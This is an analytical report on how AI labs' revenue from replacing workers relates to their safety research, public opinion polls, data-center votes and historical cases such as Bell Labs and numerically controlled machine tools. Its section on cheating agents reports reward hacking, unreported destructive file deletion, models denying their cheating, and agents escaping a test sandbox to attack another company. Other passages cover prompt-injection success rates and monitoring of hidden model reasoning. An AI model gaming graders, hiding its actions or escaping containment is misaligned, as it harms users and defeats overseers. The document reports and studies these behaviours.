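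### Whether job loss belongs in safety research

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, think safety researchers define their field too narrowly. They accept that weapons, manipulation and rogue AI are pressing problems, but argue that the greatest immediate risk may be to people's agency and "economic dignity" at work. They also argue that researchers who want AI to be beneficial can't ignore its effect on people's livelihoods.

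Hazra and colleagues cite Demirci and colleagues (2024), who found that after ChatGPT came out, postings for writing and coding work in online labor markets fell 21% relative to manual work. Image generators had a similar effect on postings for image creation, which fell 17%. Hazra and colleagues also worry that income could become less predictable. People normally borrow when young, save in middle age and spend their savings in retirement, but this only works if they can roughly predict what they will earn. If AI makes careers unstable, even people who keep their jobs may have to spend less and save more.

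Other evidence is about dependence. Hazra and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which students relied on GPT-4 while practicing math problems and then did worse without it. A lab could measure this harm and perhaps reduce it, for example by having the model give hints before answers.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best argument for treating job loss as a safety problem. People influence governments and companies partly by voting and spending, but also because those institutions need their work. If AI does the work, people could gradually lose that influence even if no model ever disobeys an instruction. This argument is close to Brynjolfsson's worry about workers losing bargaining power, and it connects wages to human control over AI, which safety researchers already consider part of their field.

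Hazra and colleagues weaken their case by making their list of risks too broad. It includes copyright, political bias in ChatGPT, college essays that sound alike, and poor countries' lack of data centers. Most of these are real problems, but if safety covers all of them, calling something a safety issue no longer helps a lab decide what to work on.

A skeptic would answer that job loss is a matter for economic policy. Safety researchers can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it wouldn't make sense to train it to refuse bookkeeping. The remedies for unemployment include insurance, retraining and taxes, and machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of these and no power to introduce them. Hazra and colleagues' own recommendations give this reply some support. They include help for displaced workers, royalties for creative work and a wider range of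 voices in AI policy, most of which would need legislation.

The reply is much less convincing about measurement. Governments can't respond well without knowing which tasks customers hand over to AI, and only the labs can see that. Even if a lab leaves the remedies to governments, it could still have a duty to find out what is happening and publish it. The reply is also convenient for the labs because it makes the harms of their main product somebody else's responsibility, though that doesn't make it wrong.

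### What the labs' economists do

The labs run economic research programs, although their safety frameworks leave the subject out. Besides the Economic Index and its studies of hiring, Anthropic has a council of outside economists. In June 2025 it began offering grants of up to $50,000 each for research on AI's economic effects. OpenAI also employs economists.

A lab can evidently sell AI that does people's work and still study workers, but the grants, at least, are small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $50,000 about every 23 seconds.

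The economics programs also seem to have no equivalent of a safety threshold. When a model gets too good at designing weapons, a safety framework requires the lab to respond, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. If the Economic Index showed that hiring of junior accountants had fallen by half in the places where companies used Claude most, Anthropic would presumably publish the result and might recommend a policy, but it hasn't committed to changing its prices, products or release dates. This difference probably matters more than the number of papers. If a lab set such a threshold and lost sales by respecting it, critics would find it hard to argue that the lab studied jobs only for appearances.

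Anthropic also has a team that studies how AI affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, nearly 81,000 users of the Claude app accepted the team's invitation to describe their hopes and fears about AI. The team has also released a dataset for outside researchers, which partly addresses Strauss and colleagues' complaint about access. Its findings lead to changes in Claude's behavior and in Anthropic's products.

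But those 81,000 people were all users. A call center worker whose employer replaced her with Claude wouldn't have received the invitation if she had never used the app herself. Research that serves both the public and the product is easier for a company to fund, but it tends to overlook people who don't use the product.

### Agents that cheat

Labs have a commercial reason to study reward hacking, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to satisfy the grader without doing the job. For example, if the grader checks only that a program passes its tests, a model might learn to delete the tests that fail. A customer who pays for an agent that does this gets broken software and a report that it works.

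In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this in ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and agents try each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

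| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These two labs also depend most on selling agents to businesses, whereas Google has advertising revenue and xAI's parent company has a rocket business. This is roughly the ranking one would expect if customers push labs to work on the risks that hurt customers.

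Rates vary within each company, which is a reason for caution. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, though the same advertising business supports all of them, and the two Claude Opus models differ by ten points. A model's size, age and training evidently matter a lot. The estimates are also rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan isn't fully independent either. It funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's model ranks first. Gray Swan publishes its results for every model, so others can at least check the ranking against their own experience.

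Another of Gray Swan's tests produced a different ranking. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it work against its user. Customers have good reason to worry about this, but two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The Claude models were close behind. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, attackers with 15 tries succeeded in 94.3% of cases. A lab's dependence on business customers predicts this ranking much less well than the earlier one.

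People who use these products do encounter cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. About 17% describe destructive actions, and 6% describe reward hacking. The project rated most of the harm as minor or negligible, but it rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from sites popular with programmers, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat overall.

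Cheating by models also matters to people who don't care about customers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A month earlier, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test had broken out of their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. A lab that feared only catastrophe would therefore want to fix cheating as much as one that feared only lost sales, so work on cheating isn't evidence of which motive is stronger.

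How hard labs work on reducing wasted tokens would reveal more about their motives. Gray Swan also tests for agents that generate far more text than they need. This costs customers money, but a lab that charges by use earns more from it, at least until customers switch to a rival. The waste is very unlikely to end civilization, so if labs worked hard to reduce it, the most natural explanation would be competition for customers.

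### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the previous year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

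Lindsey explains this by the need for new ways to monitor models, though it sounds like what happens to basic research when a company starts to care about quarterly results. Safety researchers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. That works less well as models get better at solving problems without writing their reasoning out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. The team therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity directly.

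Real incidents also created work for Anthropic, which needed to know what its models had been "thinking" when AI agents attacked outside systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has struggled to fully explain a neural network, as it once hoped to, but has had more success translating internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed products, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

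Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well. Google DeepMind earns far less from agents than Anthropic does, so revenue from replacing labor probably isn't why both teams changed direction. They may have found the old approach disappointing. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years would also be reluctant to pursue work that might take ten.

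Customers may still have had an indirect influence. Companies that hand long tasks to agents want someone to watch them, and a team that builds monitors is easier to justify in a budget than one that studies neural networks for their own sake. If the change were mainly commercial, the team would probably work first on monitoring customers' agents and much less on what Claude does inside Anthropic. A breakdown of where the team's monitors run would help settle this.

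### Research that no customer asked for

Labs also fund research with no obvious buyer. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would have little incentive to study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can examine the result. But part of the safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* rests on the company's experience with adversarially designed training, which appears to be research of this kind. Customers don't want to buy such models, although the lessons may eventually make ordinary models safer.

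It is even harder to see how replacing labor could have led Anthropic to study model welfare, the question of whether an AI model could have experiences or interests that matter morally. If Anthropic found that Claude's interests did matter, it would have to ask whether it may run millions of copies for weeks at a time, which is what it hopes to sell. Strauss and colleagues mention this research as a sign that companies have turned away from practical harm and toward speculative questions, and someone who lost a job to an AI agent might well agree.

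## Surveys and votes: what the public accepts

Americans mostly expect AI to be good for medical research and bad for jobs. This fits the claim that a lab loses public legitimacy when it earns its money by replacing workers. But pollsters nearly always ask about AI in general or about AI companies as a group, so they rarely learn whether people would judge a lab differently if it earned its money from cures.

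### Cures and jobs in the same survey

The closest comparison is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. Both asked what impact people expected AI to have on various parts of life over the next ten years. In February and March 2026, 57% expected a positive impact on "medical research and discoveries" and 16% expected a negative one. In June and July, 12% expected a positive impact on "employment and jobs" and 58% expected a negative one.

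The four months between the questions are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because 1,241 people took part in both surveys and opinions of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed in that time.

People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about medicine but just as gloomy about jobs.

| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to help medical research | Expect AI to harm jobs |
|---|---|---|
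| Never | 31% | 58% |
| Once to a few times | 52% | 59% |
| Many times or almost daily | 72% | 57% |

This is discouraging for a lab that hopes people will stop worrying about jobs once they have tried a chatbot. It doesn't show that using AI changes anyone's mind, though, because enthusiasts are more likely to use it.

However, when Annenberg asked about 13 subjects, people were even more negative about children's safety online and privacy than about jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar result from an April 2026 Fox News poll, in which voters thought AI hurt privacy by 63% to 13% and job creation by 56% to 21%. A lab that stopped selling replacements for workers would still face objections about privacy and children's safety.

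Support for AI in medicine also depends on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, asked about "health care" instead of medical research, and 43% expected more good than harm while 45% expected more harm than good. People probably associate "health care" with doctor's visits and "discoveries" with cures.

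Quinnipiac also asked whom people would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the person alone, and 81% wanted both. Most people would apparently keep the radiologist even if the software were better. They may want a second opinion, but the answers suggest that AI in medicine is popular when it finds new treatments and much less popular when it replaces the doctor.

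Support for AI in research has limits too. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults, found that 66% said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. No more than about a third wanted it to play a big role in any area Pew asked about.

Anthropic has paid for a much larger survey. The Decoder reports that YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) found that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of people overall. Picking three top hopes is different from reporting a fear, so these percentages don't show that people fear job loss more strongly than they hope for cures.

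### Growing worry about work

The polls that repeat their questions show growing fear of job losses. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers 3,488 adults, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is part of a yearly study with Bentley University.

| Pollster | What it asked about | Expected fewer jobs before | Expect fewer jobs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
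| Pew | The US over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac | Job opportunities for people | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Gallup | US jobs over the next ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% |

In Pew's surveys, the share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. Most of that rise came before the labs earned much from agents, so revenue from replacing labor can't have caused it. The recent increase in worry about jobs coincided with the growth of that revenue, but also with frequent news of layoffs and executives' predictions.

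Adults under 30 are an exception to the flat trend. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

People are less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. More people worry when the question covers their whole household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that 53% had this fear in June.

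Europeans are also pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries and found that the public tends to think AI replaces more work than it creates. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs and limited knowledge of AI and automation.

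### What people think the companies want

In May, a poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

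Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of adults must believe the companies want both to replace workers and to advance science. This is a problem for a lab that hopes to win people over by talking about cures, because a new drug program would not be news to this group and wouldn't contradict what they already think about jobs.

Answers differed somewhat by party. Among Democrats, 83% thought the companies wanted to replace workers and 70% thought they wanted scientific advances. Among Republicans, the figures were 71% and 79%.

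### The tasks workers would hand over

Workers don't object to all automation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to build a database called WORKBank. Each worker rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to completely take over tasks from their own job. Before answering, they had to think about whether they enjoyed the task and feared losing their job.

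Workers rated how much they wanted each of the 844 tasks automated, and 46.1% of the tasks had an average rating above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and several people said they would welcome help with the tedious parts but wanted to do the creative work themselves.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which tasks current systems could do. Combining the two sets of ratings gave them four zones.

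| | AI can do it | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| **Workers don't want it automated** | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match these tasks with startups backed by Y Combinator. The two zones where workers don't want automation accounted for 41.0% of the matches. They call this a critical mismatch, but workers were lukewarm or negative about more than half of the tasks, so startups that picked tasks at random would often have landed on unwanted ones too. The average number of startups per task also didn't differ significantly among the zones. The startups seem to have paid little attention to what workers want, rather than targeting the work that people most want to keep.

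That is roughly what one would expect if employers are the customers. An accountant may badly want an agent to handle expense reports, but her company decides what to buy, and it cares about cost. The startups' focus on software and business analysis also fits the other evidence on what AI developers work on. But Y Combinator's companies aren't frontier labs, and the data are from early 2025, when agents could do much less.

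Workers may want a task automated without accepting a smaller workforce. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership with the AI. In almost half of the tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary. A lab could satisfy many of these workers by selling tools for the dull parts of their jobs, but it would lose the support of some if their employers then needed fewer people.

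### Experiments on replacement and help

In a March 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want restrictions on it. The idea of replacement may have turned them against AI, or they may have already disliked AI and so expected the worst of it. Polls can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment can, by telling randomly chosen groups different things about AI.

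Granulo and colleagues randomly assigned 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States to read about a future in which AI either replaces human labor or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the replacement story had an effect, at least compared with the story about new jobs.

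The experiment measured trust in democracy rather than a lab's legitimacy. A person could lose faith in the government for failing to control AI without blaming the company that built it. The experiment also compared lost jobs with new jobs, so it doesn't show how people would react to AI that helps workers in their current jobs.

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and told some of them how AI might benefit different types of workers. The information barely changed what people expected AI to do to the economy.

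Their answers fell into four groups. The largest, at 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills and to give consumers worse products at higher prices. Another 33.5% expected it to make workers better at their jobs, 17% didn't know, and 12% thought it would make little difference. People in the first group were more likely than those in the second to favor taxing and regulating AI, and also cutting immigration. Some of the anger about AI and jobs might therefore hurt immigrants instead of AI companies.

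The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Granulo and colleagues described a whole future, while Borwein and colleagues told people about one company's use of AI. The earlier survey also took place before most people had heard of AI agents.

An Italian experiment is better designed to compare how people respond to AI replacing workers and to AI helping them. Angei (2025), in *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, planned to give three groups of employees different paragraphs of about 80 words, saying either that AI replaces work, that it raises productivity and wages, or that it forces people to keep learning new skills. A fourth group would read nothing. The study was due to run until May 2026 and would measure support for policies such as unemployment benefits and a minimum income, so even clear results would provide little evidence about whether people accept the labs.

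### Why the data-center votes say little about jobs

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers, which AI runs on, in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states. The count is CNBC's, as reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

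A data center needs as much electricity and cooling to run models for drug discovery as to run agents for a call center. Someone who voted against a data center because of power bills would presumably have voted the same way in either case.

Surveys also suggest that local costs mattered more than general dislike of AI. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its two 2026 surveys, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%. If growing fear of AI had caused the increase in opposition, both numbers should have risen. Heavy AI users were also almost as opposed to data centers as people who never used AI (60% and 64%).

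Quinnipiac gave opponents only three reasons to choose from, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Anyone who opposed the data center out of fear for their job couldn't say so. Among supporters, 77% gave job creation as a reason, so jobs may be one of the best arguments for a data center in local politics.

Some voters may still have used the measures to protest against AI in general, since towns don't vote on whether OpenAI may sell agents. An exit poll with an open-ended question about voters' reasons would help to show how many did. The votes matter to the labs whatever the reasons, because the labs need more computers to sell more work from AI models.

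### Unions and bills

Unions have mostly taken the issue of replacement to employers. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay and AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The Teamsters union backed California bills to keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. These campaigns are clearer evidence than the data-center votes that people will fight over jobs, because the unions' demands were about jobs. But the campaigns put pressure on the companies that might buy AI, and a lab would notice only if it lost sales.

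A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report to the Labor Department any layoffs due to AI. It would also cover positions they decided not to fill, which are otherwise very hard to count. These reports would provide much better evidence about replacement, though companies would still have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

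Other proposals would take money or shares from the industry. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that on the day Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares of big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centers. As Axios describes them, neither proposal distinguishes between labs that replace workers and labs that discover drugs. If politicians regulate or tax all AI companies the same way, a lab gains little politically by changing what it sells.

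### Warnings from the people selling the product

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the following month that whole classes of jobs would go away, but the world would get richer so quickly that it could consider new policies.

Their companies have made proposals to match. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas grouped by how badly AI might disrupt work. It suggested training grants for almost any scenario, a tax on computing or on tokens if the disruption was moderate, and national funds with stakes in AI if it was severe. OpenAI announced a jobs platform in September 2025, along with a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Altman also helped fund a study, published in 2024, that gave 1,000 low-income people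 $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The study is useful evidence about cash payments, but the recipients hadn't lost their jobs to AI.

OpenAI's plan trains people to use products like the ones the company sells, and it depends on there being enough jobs for them. Anthropic's list covers the possibility that there won't be enough jobs, but it leaves nearly all the action to governments.

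The warnings seem bad for business, which is one reason to believe them. They make taxes and regulation more likely, and most of the public already thinks the companies want to replace workers. Amodei has suggested a tax that Anthropic would have to pay, perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would have been about $510 million, nearly as much as its operating loss. And an executive who really expected mass unemployment would find it hard to defend keeping quiet.

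The warnings may also be good advertising. Outside researchers suspected the same of Anthropic's report on its own hiring. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said on the subject. He objected to the idea that AI is so powerful and dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry, so Huang has his own reasons to want people less frightened.

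Amodei could easily be both sincere and aware that the warnings help sales. The proposed tax is weak evidence of sincerity, because competitors would pay it too, customers would bear part of the cost, and a proposal costs nothing until it becomes law. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic spent heavily on lobbying for the tax, or started paying into a fund for displaced workers before it had to.

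There is little evidence on how the warnings affect the public. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. This result is discouraging for any lab that hopes alarming forecasts will build support for such policies.

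The warnings could even be counterproductive. Granulo and colleagues found that describing AI as a replacement for workers made people less willing to take part in decisions about it. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI isn't fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. An executive could say this while warning about job losses, but a prediction of 20% unemployment within five years may give people the impression that the future is already fixed.

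### Whether people trust science-centered labs more

Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusts labs that focus on science more than labs that sell replacements for workers. The available polls don't distinguish between the two, but they find that trust is low. Gallup reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In a CNN poll from June 2026, 69% had little or no trust that companies developing AI would do what was best for their users, according to Good Morning America. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make key decisions.

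Researchers could test whether a lab's source of revenue affects what the public accepts by asking people about a fictional lab. If the survey named real labs, many people asked about Google DeepMind would be rating Google's search engine and advertising, and others wouldn't have heard of Anthropic. Researchers could instead describe the same company to everyone, with the same model and the same risk of accidents, and vary only whether it earned its money from replacing call center staff, helping them, or developing drugs. They could then ask whether the company should be allowed to release its next model. The experiment would be cheap, and Anthropic and OpenAI both employ people who could run it.

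## Historical comparisons: how revenue shaped research in other industries

Companies funded important research long before AI labs existed, and many of their private papers have since become public through court cases and archives. Historians and economists can use these papers to see what some companies chose to study and what they dropped. Outsiders cannot yet see this at OpenAI or Anthropic. Four industries are especially useful for comparison.

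| Industry | Who paid for the research | Which claims it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Subscribers, through regulated prices | Abilities labs build, public acceptance |
| Machine tools | Mainly the US Air Force | Abilities labs build, public acceptance |
| Health research | Makers of drugs, food and cigarettes | Risks labs study |
| Social media | Advertisers | Risks labs study, public acceptance |

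### A monopoly that could afford science

AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century. By the early 1930s its network, the Bell System, served 79% of the country's telephones (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*). Regulators let the company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return, and research counted as a cost. Subscribers therefore paid for Bell Labs, which AT&T founded in 1925, whether or not its discoveries improved their telephones.

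Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor, developed the mathematical theory of information and detected the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Dubach (2026), in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, credits the labs with ten Nobel Prizes under AT&T's monopoly. The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and by 2002 the research staff had fallen from roughly 1,300 to 500. Dubach concludes that Bell Labs did its best work while it was protected from commercial pressure and declined once that protection ended.

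Bell Labs did decline, but the Nobel count is a poor measure of it because prizes often come decades after the work. Steven Chu did his prize-winning research on cooling atoms with lasers there in 1985, a year after the breakup. The telecommunications crash of 2001 also hurt the labs' new owner, Lucent, and would have led to cuts under almost any management. With only one case, it's impossible to properly separate the effects of the breakup from those of the crash.

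AT&T was replacing telephone operators with machines during the same decades, so a company could automate labor and fund basic science at the same time. But AT&T used the automation to cut its own costs rather than selling it, and its income came from telephone calls either way. The case suggests that having a secure income matters more to a company's science than what it sells to earn that income.

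Google DeepMind's recent history supports the same conclusion. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more projects like AlphaFold, the protein model. Dubach blames the race that followed ChatGPT for the change of plan. Google earned most of its revenue from advertising both before and after ChatGPT, so a new competitor can explain why DeepMind's priorities changed, but the source of Google's money can't.

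AT&T's secure income let it fund research with no commercial purpose, but the company was much less comfortable with research that might reduce the number of calls. In 1934 the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman built a working answering machine, and AT&T kept it off the market. The historian Mark Clark found in the archives that managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them.

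### What happened to the operators

In the early telephone system, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. This became harder as the network grew, because the hundredth subscriber in a town added 99 possible connections and the thousandth added 999. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. The alternative to operators was a dial on the customer's telephone that controlled switches at the exchange.

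Inventors developed automatic telephone switching in the early 1890s, and a few independent companies adopted it, but AT&T's engineers only began to recommend it for large cities in 1917. By then the equipment had improved and operators had become more expensive. This roughly fits the theory of directed technical change, though AT&T's delay also suggests that a monopoly can put off adopting a labor-saving invention for a long time.

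Feigenbaum and Gross used the switch to dial telephones to measure how automation affects workers. Cities switched at different times, often for reasons unrelated to their job markets. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that didn't. They also tracked individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to find women who had changed their names at marriage.

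The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched to automatic dialing. Ten years later, women who had been operators over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere. Former operators of all ages who still had jobs were about ten points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

Younger women who hadn't yet started work did much better. Their overall employment rate didn't fall, because they found jobs as typists, secretaries and waitresses, including office jobs in industries that had never employed secretaries. But the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers weren't hiring.

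Feigenbaum and Gross provide unusually good causal evidence about automation but much weaker evidence about what directs research, because they study where AT&T installed the switching equipment, not why its engineers worked on switching instead of something else.

The public response seems to have been mild. Local newspapers covered the changeovers and what happened to the operators, and telephone companies asked other businesses to hire them. In one government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had found work a year later, many after a period of unemployment and at lower pay. There were no opinion polls to show whether people thought less of AT&T. The mild response is a poor guide to how people would react if AI affected many occupations at once, because each city lost one kind of job and most families didn't include an operator.

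### The machinist and the tape

Cities where operators had formed unions by 1920 were somewhat more likely to get dial telephones, but city size explained far more. The historian David Noble thought that managers' wish to control their workers mattered much more in the machine-tool industry.

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into parts. In the 1940s skilled machinists guided these tools by hand, and engineers developed two ways to automate the work. With record-playback, a machinist made one part while the machine recorded its movements on tape, and the machine could then repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer translated the engineering drawing into coded instructions, so no machinist had to make a part first.

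Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, examines why numerical control won out over other ways of automating machine tools. Most of the funding came from the Air Force, which needed parts with difficult shapes for fast aircraft and spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. At first, only one toolmaker was interested enough to invest its own money. The Air Force then agreed to pay for more than 100 of the machines and for aircraft companies to learn to use them, and toolmakers' research spending grew eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

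The Air Force's money affected the design of the machines as well as the amount of research. The toolmakers competed to meet military specifications and had little reason to make a cheap machine. The Air Force also promoted a programming language called APT, which could describe almost any shape but required large computers and highly trained programmers. Noble argues that promoting APT held back simpler languages for a decade and shut small workshops out of military contracts.

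Noble's more controversial argument is that managers wanted control over production. Machinists could slow down production because only they knew how fast a job could go. General Electric started its automation project soon after the largest strike in its history and kept the project secret. When the company demonstrated record-playback, one visitor reportedly asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both record-playback and numerical control told Noble that numerical control put managers in charge of the process.

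Record-playback would have kept machinists in charge, but it probably wouldn't have saved most of their jobs, since one good recording could replace many hours of skilled work. It is therefore an imperfect example of augmentation, but it shows that two machines can save similar amounts of labor and still leave workers with very different amounts of power.

Noble admitted that record-playback could not make the Air Force's most complex parts and that numerical control promised larger savings on labor and equipment, but critics thought he should have given these technical and economic reasons more weight. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, describes the polarized response to his 1984 book, which expanded the argument. The labor historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism, and Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the book, objected that it neglected economic explanations.

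In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, the toolmaking executive B. Kuttner wrote that numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that 90% of the machines were in small workshops where an experienced machinist still ran the process. The journalist James Fallows replied with survey figures from 1983, in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. That made Kuttner's 90% look far too high.

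But the same plants had 60% of machine tools of every kind. So by 1983 large companies were no more inclined to use numerical control than small ones, which weakens the idea that it appealed mainly to managers of big, strike-prone factories. The figures don't show why companies chose it in the 1950s, when only those with government contracts could afford it.

Japan offers a better test, because toolmakers there designed for a different customer. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) describe how Japanese companies, with government support, developed cheaper, less precise machines in the late 1960s for small and medium-sized manufacturers. By 1981 Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and the United States had about 10%.

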